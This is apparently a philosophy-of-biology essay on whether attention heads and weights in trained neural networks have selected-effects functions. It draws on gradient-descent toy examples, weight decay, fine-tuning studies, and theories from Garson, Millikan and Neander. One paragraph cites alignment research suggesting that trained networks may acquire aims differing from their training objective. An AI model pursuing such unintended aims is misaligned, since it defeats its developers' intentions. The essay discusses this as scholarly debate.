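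Copying looks more promising in a network, because a head at one training step closely resembles the same head a step earlier, and the earlier head causes that resemblance. But each head has exactly one successor at every step, so there is no differential reproduction. If gradient descent selects components at all, it must do so by retention.

### Rocks on a beach

Many things outlast others without having functions. Kingsbury's example is a beach of rocks, where the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain because they are hard. If retention were enough to give something a function, a rock's hardness would have the function of resisting erosion, and a hard rock that eroded anyway would have malfunctioned. Biologists don't talk about rocks that way, and Garson wants his definition to fit broadly with how they use the word "function".

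Garson's first answer was that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Scattered rocks don't meet this condition, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks by the shore, where the waves rub the rocks together and the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. Garson replied that each member of a population must interact with many others, while a rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. So Peter Schulte described a rockfall, in which the rocks keep smashing into one another down a mountain, and Brandon Conley suggested a rock tumbler.

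Schulte thought the rocks lack competition. When two mice race for one food pellet, the faster mouse harms the slower one by doing what benefits itself. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and even wears away a little. Garson accepts most of this but thinks Schulte's definition of competition is too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others while helping itself, but it isn't competing with them, because competition requires something that the rivals compete over. Garson also sees no reason to exclude cooperation, since animals at a waterhole can help one another reach the water as well as get in one another's way.

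He therefore revised the theory. The members of a population must now be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects through a shared resource, with each member's use of it helping or hindering the others' use. Rocks in a tumbler share no such resource, so their hardness has no function.

Conley instead takes the rocks to show that Garson should never have dropped the requirement of reproduction. Garson answers that requiring reproduction doesn't exclude lifeless things either. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and one can imagine a machine that happens to duplicate the smoother ball bearings passing through it, but neither crystals nor bearings can malfunction. Pierrick Bourrat objects that biologists define populations in several ways and that Garson has picked the one he needs. Garson replies that whether things affect one another is a fact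 about the world, whereas a boundary such as "the wolves of Idaho" depends on who draws it.

Garson and Papineau also suggested excluding the rocks by requiring selection to be cumulative. Natural selection is often cumulative, with each adaptation building on earlier ones, while erosion sorts the rocks only once. Gradient descent would easily meet this requirement, since every step starts from the result of the last. But Garson and Papineau doubt that functions always require cumulative selection. The dark form of the peppered moth spread in nineteenth-century Manchester because it was better hidden in a polluted landscape. That was a simple change in a simple trait, and many people would still say that the dark wings are for camouflage.

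The final revision excludes the rocks, but much now depends on what counts as a resource. For a neural network, the best candidate is the error still to be corrected.

### Two weights and one error

A network with two weights can show this. Its output is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0.5, where 1 and 0.5 are fixed inputs, and the target is 1. The loss is half the squared error, both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.5.

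At first the output is 0 and the error is 1. Each weight's update is the step size times the error times the weight's input, so w₁ rises to 0.5 and w₂ to 0.25. The output is now 0.625 and the error is 0.375. In the second step, w₂ rises by 0.5 × 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.094. Without the first component, the output after one step would have been only 0.125, the error would have been 0.875, and w₂ would have risen by about 0.219 in the second step, so the first component cut the second one's growth in that step by more than half.

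The effect lasts, with w₁ eventually settling at 0.8 and w₂ at 0.4. Alone, they would have grown to 1 and 2. Each component leaves less error for the other to correct, much as each animal drinking at a pool leaves less water for the others. Components can also cooperate, as the parts of an induction circuit do when they speed up one another's growth. Either competition or cooperation fits Garson's definition of a population.

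But an animal needs water to survive, whereas these weights don't need error to persist. Once the error is gone, gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Error only makes them grow, and Garson's definition is about persistence.

Weight decay changes this. If every step also removes 5% of each weight, a weight that contributes nothing shrinks to about half its size in 14 steps. The two useful weights settle at about 0.74 and 0.37, leaving a persistent error of about 0.07. The corrections caused by this error exactly replace what decay removes. Each useful weight stays above zero only because it is still helping to reduce the error, so it is retained because of its effect, and its retention depends on a resource that the weights share.

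The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied is an even closer match to the rat's two synapses, because under weight decay its circuit for addition outlasted its memorised answers. The match is still imperfect, because the circuit and the memorised answers shared many weights and were not two separate items of one type.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced Loss Change Allocation, which measures how much each weight contributed to past improvement. At each training step, it multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Because the slope changes during the step, the method uses a weighted average of the slopes at the start, middle and end, counting the middle one four times.

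In the two-weight example, the average slope for w₁ is −0.6875. Multiplying this by the weight's movement of 0.5 gives a contribution of −0.344. For w₂, both the slope and the movement are half as large, so the contribution is −0.086. The two contributions add up to the whole fall in the loss, from 0.5 to 0.070, with 80% coming from w₁ and 20% from w₂.

Unlike the allocation, which records how the improvement came about, an ablation after that first step shows what the network now relies on. Setting w₁ back to zero raises the loss by 0.313, and setting w₂ back to zero raises it by 0.055. This ratio of about 85 to 15 differs from the allocation, even in a network this small.

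Lan and colleagues applied their method to small networks that classify handwritten digits or tiny colour photographs. Training was very noisy. Of the weights that had any effect at a given step, an average of 50% to 58% reduced the loss, depending on the network and the training method, and the rest increased it. No group of weights always helped. A typical weight helped at about half the steps and hurt at the rest, and in one photograph classifier the weights reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average.

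Whole layers could be harmful too. In ten runs of that classifier, the changes to the first and last layers raised the loss over the course of training, while the changes to every other layer lowered it. When the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network ended up with a lower loss than usual. They suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere, so they tested this by adjusting its training to use more recent information. The last layer then began to help, and the layers next to it helped less and eventually began to hurt. This is evidence that components of a working network affect one another's share of the improvement, as the two weights do.

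The layers also tended to learn at the same moments. In one digit classifier, improvement often peaked in all three layers at the same step. The researchers counted 9.4 such coincidences on average, compared with 0.4 when they randomly shifted each layer's timing by up to two steps. Credit for a sudden improvement may therefore belong to several layers jointly.

Noise alone doesn't rule out selection, since chance also affects which zebras survive. A more serious problem with inferring functions from these figures is that the method gives credit only for *changes* to weights, so a weight that doesn't change gets none, however useful it is. The frozen last layer received no credit, although every answer the network gave passed through it.

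Weights in the digit classifiers can also persist without being useful. In one classifier, about 20% of the weights typically had no effect on the loss, mostly because they were attached to pixels that are blank in every image. Lan and colleagues did not use weight decay, so nothing would have moved these weights from their random starting values, and they lasted as long as the useful ones. Garson's theory gives them no function, because nothing they do explains why they lasted. But if useless weights also last, it is hard to say that training selectively retained the useful ones.

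### Does it matter that the changes are directed?

Mutations occur whether or not they would benefit the organism, and selection then acts on the results, whereas gradient descent calculates a beneficial direction before it changes any weights. In the two-weight example, w₂ contributes nothing to the output while it is zero, so nothing it has done explains its rise to 0.25. It rises because of what a small increase *would* do. This process resembles a designer's foresight more than a history of useful effects.

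This objection is weaker than it looks, because it concerns where a change comes from. Some philosophers of biology, including Elliott Sober, hold that natural selection never explains the origin of a trait either. Mutation supplies the trait, and selection explains only why it remains or spreads. If that is enough to give stripes a function, then a theory of components' functions should be based on what keeps components as they are. Once w₂ has grown, its effect does help keep it from shrinking. If a disturbance reduced w₂, the error would increase, and the next steps would raise both w₂ and w₁.

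The difference between random and directed change also nearly disappears in one limiting case. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that starts with one network and adds a small random number to every weight at once. If the loss doesn't rise, the procedure keeps the mutated network. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔL) and otherwise returns to the previous one. With a larger β, it rejects harmful mutations more often.

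They proved that when the mutations are very small, each weight w drifts at the rate

−(βσ²/2)(∂L/∂w),

plus random noise, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with βσ²/2 as its learning rate. If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the weights still follow the gradient on average, but the speed no longer depends on how steep it is. Simulations agreed with the mathematics. In a network with 7,489 adjustable numbers, averaging over 100 runs of random mutation gave almost the same network as gradient descent.

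The result undermines the idea that directed change is wholly different from random trial and error. It even suggests that gradient descent is better at separating helpful changes from harmful ones. Suppose both weights in the small example are at zero, and a mutation raises w₁ by 0.02 and lowers w₂ by 0.02. The output rises by 0.01 and the loss falls, so the mutation procedure keeps both changes, even though the change to w₂ was harmful. Such accidents cancel out only over many mutations, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight at every step according to that weight's own effect.

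But selected-effects theories are about why an item is there, and the proof only shows where the weights go. Two histories can lead to the same weights even though only one of them involved trying variants and rejecting some. The mutation procedure is also very different from natural selection. It compares one network with one altered version of it, and Whitelam and colleagues say that their result does not extend to more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information. At most, then, someone who grants functions to the products of tiny random mutations but denies them to the products of gradient descent has to explain why it matters so much whether a procedure tests a small change or calculates its result.

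Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, have argued about whether comparing gradient descent to evolution helps predict what aims a network will acquire. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), used evolution as an example of an optimisation process that produced creatures with aims of their own. Humans care about many things besides passing on their genes, so a network might acquire aims that differ from its training objective. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), criticises inferences from evolution to AI training. He thinks human learning within a lifetime is a better comparison, because gradient descent changes the network directly, while evolution mostly shaped how human brains learn.

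Pope's point is about how AI systems will behave, but it is also relevant to functions. If he is right, the biological process most like gradient descent is the one that kept one of the rat's synapses and removed the other. Zebras are then the wrong comparison, and it matters less that a network has no ancestors. The objection that gradient descent need not eliminate anything still applies. Garson and Papineau weaken it slightly, because they also allow for cases in which the brain only strengthens one group of synapses more than another, much as w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂ in the two-weight network. But if strengthening is enough, the theory depends less on one thing outlasting another.

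### Functions without rivals

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a theory that doesn't depend on rivals in the same way. It applies to outcomes that a system produces reliably, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Such an outcome can be one of the system's functions if its consequences have helped to stabilise the system's tendency to produce it. This can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the survival of the individual organism.

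Training looks like a clear case of learning from feedback. A network's correct predictions lead to weights that keep producing them, whether or not any component outcompetes another. The drawback is that Shea's functions belong first to what the whole system achieves. A component matters because it helps to explain how the system achieves it, which brings back some of the dependence on explanation in Cummins's account. If two heads both help a network to predict repeated text, the stabilised outcome is the prediction, and saying what each head is for takes further analysis.

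A component might also have what Millikan calls a derived proper function, which an item gets from whatever produced it. Roloff illustrates this in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* with one of Millikan's examples. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism whose function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. On a particular leaf, the mechanism therefore has the function of producing that leaf's shade of green, even if no chameleon has ever sat on anything of that shade before. The green pattern in turn has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism hides the chameleon by producing that pattern.

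A product inherits only the functions that its producer performs by making it. When a bee has found nectar to the southeast, the mechanism that produces its dance has the function of matching the dance to that location. The mechanism also has two functions that it performs through the dance, sending other bees southeast and bringing in nectar, and the dance inherits only these two.

Conley thinks this is enough for synapses. Evolution selected the mechanisms that keep some synapses and prune others, so the synapses they keep can have derived functions without any selection among the synapses themselves. Garson agrees that this would work but finds it roundabout. He asks why we should deny functions to things that don't reproduce and then use an extra distinction to restore them. Roloff replies that the distinction isn't extra. Some mechanisms have the function of producing something that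 fits its circumstances, and a derived function just describes more specifically what such a mechanism is supposed to achieve in a given case. Garson's own theory would need the same idea.

To apply this to a network, we need a producer that already has a function, and gradient descent is a good candidate. Programmers have kept copying training code because it produces networks with a low loss, which looks like the kind of history Millikan requires. The code's function would be to produce weights that fit whatever data it receives, as the chameleon's skin fits its background. A head that forms during training on English text would then have the derived function of helping to predict English text. It would not matter that the changes were directed, that nothing was eliminated or that there was only one network.

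This route is easier than Garson's, but it gives every component the same general function of helping to lower the loss, because every component comes from the same procedure. A bee's dance gets a more specific function because there is a regular relation between where the nectar is and how the bee dances. No comparable rule determines which head should do induction and which should encode tasks. Millikan also allows a product to have a derived function as long as its production roughly resembles the normal process, because otherwise a malformed organ or a false belief could not count as defective. Weights attached to permanently blank pixels might therefore have the function of lowering the loss, though they could never do so.

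The two theories can have different implications when feedback rewards the wrong thing. Garson and Papineau discuss addiction, in which a drug causes a release of dopamine whether or not anything good has happened, and this strengthens the synapses that led to taking the drug. They say those synapses acquire the function of getting the drug. They think this function can't derive from the learning mechanism, because evolution designed that mechanism to pursue real rewards. Roloff disagrees, arguing that the process is close enough to the normal one for the synapses to have derived functions, since the strengthening works as usual and only the cause of the dopamine is abnormal.

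Suppose, similarly, that a network learns to recognise wolves from photographs in which every wolf is standing in snow, and one component comes to detect snow. On Garson's theory, if training selects components, this component's function is to detect snow, because that activity explains why it lasted. On the derived account, its function comes from the training procedure and from what its users keep it for, which is presumably to recognise wolves. So when the component responds to an empty snowfield, it performs its function well on Garson's theory and badly on the derived account. Roloff thinks an item can have both functions, one from its own retention and one from its producer, and Garson accepts that such functions can conflict. But if the component has both, an engineer who asks whether it has malfunctioned will get two answers.

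### What has been said about trained networks

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe the training of language models as a form of artificial selection in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained. They don't think it matters to teleosemantics that the changes to the weights are directed. They argue that optimisation, in training as in evolution, creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

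They use this to answer the objection that language models can't represent the world because their training only rewards predicting the next word. Keeping track of the world may be a good way to predict words, in which case training selects for it. One of their main examples is a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board, but a separate program could work out from the network's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Tracking the board helps to predict legal moves, so it is a plausible function for this activity.

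The example is good evidence that the activity has a causal role, but the claim about selection needs more support than Goldstein and Levinstein give it. Gradient descent replaces the current weight configuration at every step, whether or not that configuration lowers the loss, so strictly speaking it doesn't retain configurations. A component may persist by staying roughly the same through many replacements, but to say that it persists because of its effect, one has to look at what training does to it. A selected-effects theory also requires selection rather than a clear sense of a goal. A sculptor, for example, has a goal and a normal way of pursuing it but does not select among rival statues.

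Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* makes narrower use of functions. It explains what an AI system's terms refer to largely by causal history, and uses function to explain what it is for the system to apply a term to something, as when a program classifies a loan applicant as high-risk. This requires the classification as a whole to have a function, which it could have on Shea's theory, or as a derived function, without any selection among the system's parts. Goldstein and Levinstein attach functions to particular configurations of weights, and general facts about gradient descent are not enough to establish that those configurations have functions. Training can come close to the selection that Garson describes when there is weight decay and components reduce the same remaining error, but not when useless weights stay at their initial values.

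## When does a component gain a function, and when does it lose one?

Suppose that training selects components, and that a component's function is the effect for which training has kept it. A component's whole history fits into one training run, sometimes into a few thousand steps, so it must start without a function and may later lose the one it gains.

### The first useful performance

On a historical theory, an item can't have a function the first time it does something useful, because it hasn't yet been retained for doing that. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, count this among the standard objections to selected-effects theories. If a mutation produces a new organ that helps its owner survive, the organ has no proper function because it has no history of selection. They ask whether it would become functional only in the next generation,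 which they find counterintuitive.

The rat's two synapses follow the same order on a shorter timescale. S1 first leads the rat to food. For Garson and Papineau, it gets its function only later, when the brain keeps it and eliminates S2.

Networks start with random weights, so some components are useful before training begins. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, an input of 1 and a target of 1, so that its output is w, and the loss is half the squared error. If w happens to start at 0.3, the loss is 0.245. Setting w to zero would raise the loss to 0.5, so the weight already has a helpful causal role by luck.

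The first correction raises w by 0.35. It would have been 0.5 if w had started at zero, so the lucky start made the correction smaller. Under gradient descent, the size of a correction depends on the remaining error, which success reduces. This differs from the rat's brain, where success strengthens the synapse that produced it.

Now suppose w starts at exactly 1. There is no error, so gradient descent never changes the weight. It is useful throughout, but on Garson's theory it never gains a function, because it would have lasted just as long if it had been useless. Weight decay changes this, as it did for the two-weight network. If each step also removes 5% of the weight, w falls to 0.95 after one step, which creates an error. From then on, corrections replace part of what decay removes, and w settles at about 0.91 instead of shrinking toward zero. The weight was useful from the start, but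 it gains a function only when its usefulness begins to protect it from decay.

A defender of selected effects can accept that a component has no function when it first does something useful. The theory is about why an item is there, and at that point it is there by luck. That seems right for a weight at step zero, and it doesn't deny that the weight helps. A component could have a derived function sooner, from the first correction onwards, as a product of the training procedure. García-Valdecasas and Deacon prefer to define function by the work an organism does now to counter its own tendency towards disorder. Their definition would allow a new organ to have a function immediately, but it probably excludes network components, since a network does no work to keep itself going.

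### An accidental network

Millikan's accidental double, whose heart has no function, resembles the better-known Swampman, which the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Swampman is an exact physical replica of Davidson, formed by a chance collision of particles. Davidson's friends and family would notice nothing odd about the replica. But if functions come from history and mental content comes from functions, Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, which many people find hard to accept.

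A network can have a swamp double too. Suppose someone draws random starting weights and happens to get exactly the weights of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add, which is possible but extremely unlikely. Removing the five frequencies would damage the double exactly as much as the original, yet none of the double's components would have a proper function. An ordinary copy of a checkpoint differs because its weights were copied from the original's, so the original's training explains their values too.

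The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of reply, one of which tries to weaken the intuition. Things that look organised for a purpose almost always have a history of selection or design, so we are used to inferring a function from the look alone. The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, perfect except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. The gauge wasn't made to measure fuel, so it isn't failing at anything, even though we may be tempted to call it broken.

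The other reply, which Millikan also makes about her double, is that the intuition is irrelevant. If having a function depends on hidden history, then looking functional doesn't settle whether something has one. Dretske's car example is persuasive about functions but less so about minds, because many philosophers think that conscious experience depends only on a person's present physical state. If they are right, Swampman would have experiences, and it would presumably seem to him that he was seeing things.

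Training starts to act on a lucky component immediately, which is an important difference from Swampman. Even Swampman might soon gain functions. On Garson's theory, his synapses would acquire them as soon as his brain kept some synapses and pruned others because of what they did.

### When can a component be wrong?

Dretske also tried to explain when a signal becomes capable of error. He started from indication. A signal indicates a condition if the probability of the condition is one, given the signal and normal background circumstances. Because this definition rules out error and a representation can be wrong, indicating a condition is not enough to represent it.

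He solved this by dividing the signal's history in two. During a learning period, the animal recruits an internal signal to control some movement because the signal indicates something. A young bird might recruit a signal that occurs only when a hawk is overhead, and use it to trigger fleeing. After the learning period, the signal has the function of indicating hawks, so it is wrong if a hawk-shaped toy sets it off.

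Jerry Fodor objected in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that no principled line separates the learning period, when experience shapes a signal, from the later period, when the signal is simply used. He also argued that the theory ignores the fact that the toy would have set off the signal during the learning period too, if it had flown past then. So the signal was arguably tied to hawks or hawk-shaped toys from the start, and the later response to a toy is not a mistake.

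A network's training ends at a known step, but that step is a poor way to mark the end of a component's learning period, because it usually depends on a budget or a deadline and reaching it doesn't change the components. Suppose the learning period were the whole of training, and a head picked out the wrong word at step 5,000. This would be an error if the engineers stopped training there but not if they continued to step 100,000, even though the weights at step 5,000 would be identical in both cases.

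Barry Loewer found a related problem in a later version of Dretske's theory. Dretske worried that a signal might be about the cues an animal uses to detect a hawk, such as a certain pattern of light, and not about the hawk. He therefore required that the animal be able to keep learning new cues for the same thing, so that the signal could not represent any fixed list of cues. Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is then complete and the signal could represent it. The same problem arises for a network, whose list is complete after the last training example.

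Strict indication, which requires that a signal have no false alarms during recruitment, fits training even less well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor doubted that signals often meet this requirement. Networks learn largely from their mistakes, so gradient descent would hardly ever recruit a component that met it.

Neander's theory of content avoids this requirement. The mechanism that produces a signal must have been selected for responding to a condition, but it need not have responded *only* to that condition. A response can therefore be in error as soon as there has been some selection for it. Each response reaches this point at its own time, so no single moment ends the learning period for the whole network.

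A head that attends to the right earlier word 60% of the time at step 5,000 may already have a function. Millikan points out that sperm are for fertilising eggs, even though nearly all of them fail to do so. If training has kept the head because of its successes, its misses are failures to perform its function. But a failure isn't always a malfunction. A zebra's stripes may fail to deter a very hungry fly even if nothing is wrong with them.

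We need the head's history to decide whether it is malfunctioning, because an unfinished head and a malfunctioning one could have the same weights at step 5,000 and make the same mistakes. Suppose the head misses only words that last appeared a long way back. If it has never been able to find those words, training can't have kept it for finding them, and the head is unfinished rather than defective. But if it could find them at step 4,000, training kept it partly for that, and a noisy update then destroyed the ability, the head is malfunctioning.

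This depends on describing the head's function quite narrowly. If its function is just to find the earlier word, missing a distant one is a failure in both cases. Records of the training examples could help by showing which successes lowered the loss, but we couldn't use them to determine how finely to divide those successes into kinds.

### Does the theory assume what it has to explain?

So far, the discussion has assumed that something in the network uses a component's signal. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that this assumption is a serious problem for several theories of the mind, including teleosemantics, when they try to explain how a system first comes to have representations.

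Wu is interested in states that are directed at something, that the system uses in ways that depend on what they are about, and that can be wrong in a way that counts as failure within the system's own organisation. Wu accepts that the selection on which teleosemantics relies involves no representation, but argues that the problem lies in the organised use of the state. If the system already uses its states as representations, the theory has assumed what it had to explain. Wu objects to Dretske on the same grounds, because recruiting a signal requires an organisation that the signal can guide.

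Wu thinks that calling the organisation innate doesn't help, because we can then ask how evolution first produced it. Every explanation takes something for granted, and classical genetics could take genes for granted because it was trying to explain inheritance, not genes. But explaining the first representation by a mechanism that already uses representations assumes what it is meant to explain, much like explaining the first replicator by genetic replication.

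The argument depends on what "use" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people often confuse: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later processing could use, and whether it actually affects later processing. Some of these can be true without the others. For instance, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use that information.

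The induction circuit that Singh and colleagues studied is a good test of Wu's argument because we can follow its development from random weights. At the start, the first layer's activity already varies with the input, so it carries information. It is therefore a representation in the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues describe, which includes any internal state that depends on the data. The second layer's weights are also random, so it responds to this activity only slightly and to no particular purpose. But gradient descent can build on that slight response, and improvement in each layer then speeds up improvement in the other.

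This explanation requires only that one layer's activity affects the next and that both affect the loss. The second layer doesn't have to treat the signal as standing for an earlier word already. The engineers did connect the layers in advance, but connections are not representations. If "use" means an effect on later processing, use can develop together with the signal, and Wu's regress doesn't arise.

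Wu anticipates this reply and answers that a physical description of the stages doesn't explain why the final states count as representations. That is true of the description alone, but a teleosemanticist will add that the final states count as representations because training kept the signal and its use because of what the two achieved together. One may reject this, especially if representation requires that a system's failures register within its own organisation, since an induction head has no obvious way of registering its failures. But that objection is about what a representation is, and it doesn't show that the account is circular.

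Wu's demand for more than information is still reasonable. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the person reaches left for things on the right, although their visual system contains as much information about where those things are as anyone else's. Information alone doesn't explain why this is a mistake, and the explanation also has to include something that uses the information in one way and not another.

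### Parts built in stages

Evolution also builds complicated things gradually, and philosophers have disagreed about how much of this selection explains. Sober argues that selection explains why most zebras have stripes, but not why a particular zebra has them. The genes that zebra inherited and how it developed would explain that. Neander replied that selection can be cumulative, and that cumulative selection helps explain how new traits arise.

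Suppose a trait needs two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, and the first is useful by itself. If one animal in each generation is born with the first mutation, the chance that it also gets the second is one in a million. If selection spreads the first mutation until 10,000 animals are born with it in each generation, the chance that at least one of them also gets the second is about 1%. Selection for the first mutation has therefore made the complete trait about 10,000 times more likely to appear in a given generation.

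Garson accepts that selection can do this by multiplying a trait's precursors, but he suspects Sober is right about individual animals. He doesn't think this matters for functions, because biologists who attribute a function to stripes want to know why zebras in general have them. That answer doesn't apply as easily to a network, where we may want to explain a single head.

Sober's point is plausible because natural selection changes which zebras exist without changing any individual zebra. Gradient descent, however, changes the attention head itself. An earlier stage of the head's development makes a later one more likely by changing the weight updates that follow, without anything having to be copied. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, for example, supplying the first layer's computation made the rest of the circuit form much sooner. The earlier stage is therefore part of the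 reason this particular network reached the later one.

If so, a component can also acquire functions in stages. Before eyes had lenses, a patch of light-sensitive cells could already have the function of detecting shadows. The first-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network contributed directly to the predictions early in training and only later contributed through the second layer. If training kept them for each contribution in turn, they had a function before the induction circuit existed and gained another when the circuit began to work. We therefore need to specify which effect we mean before we can say when such a head became functional.

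### New uses for old parts

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a feature that is useful now but was not built by selection for its present use. Feathers are a standard example, since they probably helped animals keep warm before they helped any fly. Gould and Vrba reserved "function" for what selection had built a feature to do, and called the new benefit an "effect". If selection then reshaped the feathers for flight, flight would be the function of the reshaped parts.

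Exaptation therefore raises the same problem as a component's first useful performance. When an induction head first helps to encode a task, that help is only an effect. It becomes a function when training starts to maintain or reshape the head because of that help. The head could then have both functions for a while before losing the old one.

If a theory counted all past selection, a component could never lose an old function. Penguins' flippers and emus' wings descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flying, but they are no longer for flying. In the 1990s, Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed "modern history" versions of the selected-effects theory, which count only recent selection. For Godfrey-Smith, a trait's function is whatever it does that explains why selection has recently maintained it.

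Neander and Alexander Rosenberg instead trace a trait's lineage back through its ancestors and divide it wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. A present trait has that effect as its function only if there was selection for the effect in the trait's own segment. This avoids having to say how recent the selection must be, but someone still has to find where it starts and stops, and in noisy training that might happen many times.

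Either approach helps with the head that moves from induction to encoding tasks. The decline in its induction score is a malfunction only if training was still maintaining the head for induction when the score fell. Otherwise, the decline is no more a malfunction than an emu's inability to fly. The same distinction would apply to the vestigial components that Saphra describes.

### What counts as recent in training?

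Griffiths gave the most usable test for whether a trait has a function. As García-Valdecasas and Deacon report it, the trait must have contributed to its own prevalence during the last evolutionarily significant period. A period is significant if it is long enough that we would expect the trait to have regressed had it contributed nothing to fitness. For a network, the corresponding period is the number of training steps a useless component takes to deteriorate.

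Weight decay gives a rough estimate of what counts as recent. In one common method, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, typical values for a language model, a weight that gets no gradient updates loses 0.003% per step and halves in about 23,000 steps. By this estimate, an effect that last helped a component survive 1,000 steps ago is recent, but 200,000 steps ago is too long.

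But engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. At a tenth of the earlier rate, the same weight would take about 230,000 steps to halve, which is longer than many training runs. "Recent" would then cover many more steps at the end of training than in the middle. Without weight decay, a weight that receives no gradient updates never shrinks, so by Griffiths's test it might never lose its function.

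These figures are based on decay alone. Corrections that serve other purposes may overwrite a useless component much sooner. Researchers could measure this by taking a checkpoint with an induction head and continuing training on text without repetition, so that induction no longer helped. The number of steps before the head lost its ability would be a direct estimate of the relevant period for that head, though the new text might also change the network in other ways.

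A finished network raises a different problem, because selection stops once its weights are frozen. Peter Schwartz noticed a similar problem in biology. If a trait stops varying for a while, selection cannot act on it, even though it is as useful as ever. He suggested that the trait keeps its function during that time if it goes on being useful. On this view, an induction head in a frozen network still has the function of induction as long as it continues to help. Without Schwartz's addition, the head could eventually lose that function even though it still worked perfectly.

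### Fine-tuning as a test case

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. It resembles moving a species to a new environment. Some components may keep their functions, some may gain new ones, and others may end up with none.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes a network's abilities in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They mostly used small networks and artificial tasks, so that they knew which abilities the original training had produced. Fine-tuning often seemed to remove an ability, but it rarely changed the underlying mechanism. The networks typically learned a small addition, which the researchers called a wrapper, that changed the behaviour but left the ability intact. Further fine-tuning on a task that needed the ability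 brought it back within a few steps.

Griffiths's test suggests that such a hidden ability is not vestigial. Suppose the fine-tuning lasts 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1. Decay would then shrink a weight that received no corrections by only about 0.3%. Unless other corrections damaged it, a useless mechanism would have had almost no time to regress, so the hidden one keeps its old function.

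Other components keep their function and perform it better after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues studied how language models track which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics did this much better than the original model. The researchers found largely the same circuit in the original and fine-tuned models, and it worked in roughly the same way, by tracking the position of the correct object in the text. The fine-tuned models improved mainly because they handled this positional information better.

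This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show what the fine-tuning selected for. Handling positions well may have helped with the mathematics, and better tracking of boxes may have been a side effect. If so, the circuit still had the function it gained in its original training, which was to keep track of things, and the *improvement* in tracking boxes was an exaptation.

Fine-tuning can change a circuit substantially, though both studies might suggest that it leaves circuits mostly alone. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), Xu Wang and colleagues chose mathematical tasks on which the original models did poorly, so that the models had more to learn from fine-tuning. The circuits before and after fine-tuning shared many components, but the connections between the components changed considerably. Whether fine-tuning reuses a circuit or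 replaces it therefore depends partly on whether we identify the circuit by its components or by how they work together. A head may keep its own operation but lose the function it had in the old circuit.

### Two selection processes, one component

Fine-tuning is a second round of selection, so it can favour an effect opposite to the one the original training favoured. Suppose a model's original training on internet text keeps a component that recognises hostile conversations and makes an insulting reply more likely. Engineers then fine-tune the model to be polite. Recognising hostility is still useful, so fine-tuning keeps the component but reverses its influence, and its function is now to make insults less likely. If the reversal is incomplete and the component sometimes still promotes an insult, it is failing at its new function, even though it is doing what the original training selected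 it for.

Harriet Fagerberg considers conflicts like this a reason to reject Garson's theory. If selection within a lifetime can create functions, as evolution does, the same trait can acquire contrary functions, so that performing one means failing to perform the other. For example, an antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and later acquire the function of attacking the body's own healthy tissue.

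Garson doesn't regard this as a defect. He argues that nobody would reject a theory of how people form beliefs because it implied that someone can hold two conflicting beliefs. He also argues that restricting functions to those that come from evolution, as the traditional theory does, wouldn't prevent conflicts of function, because natural selection can act on groups as well as individuals. Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, selection between individuals may favour sexually aggressive males while selection between groups works against them.

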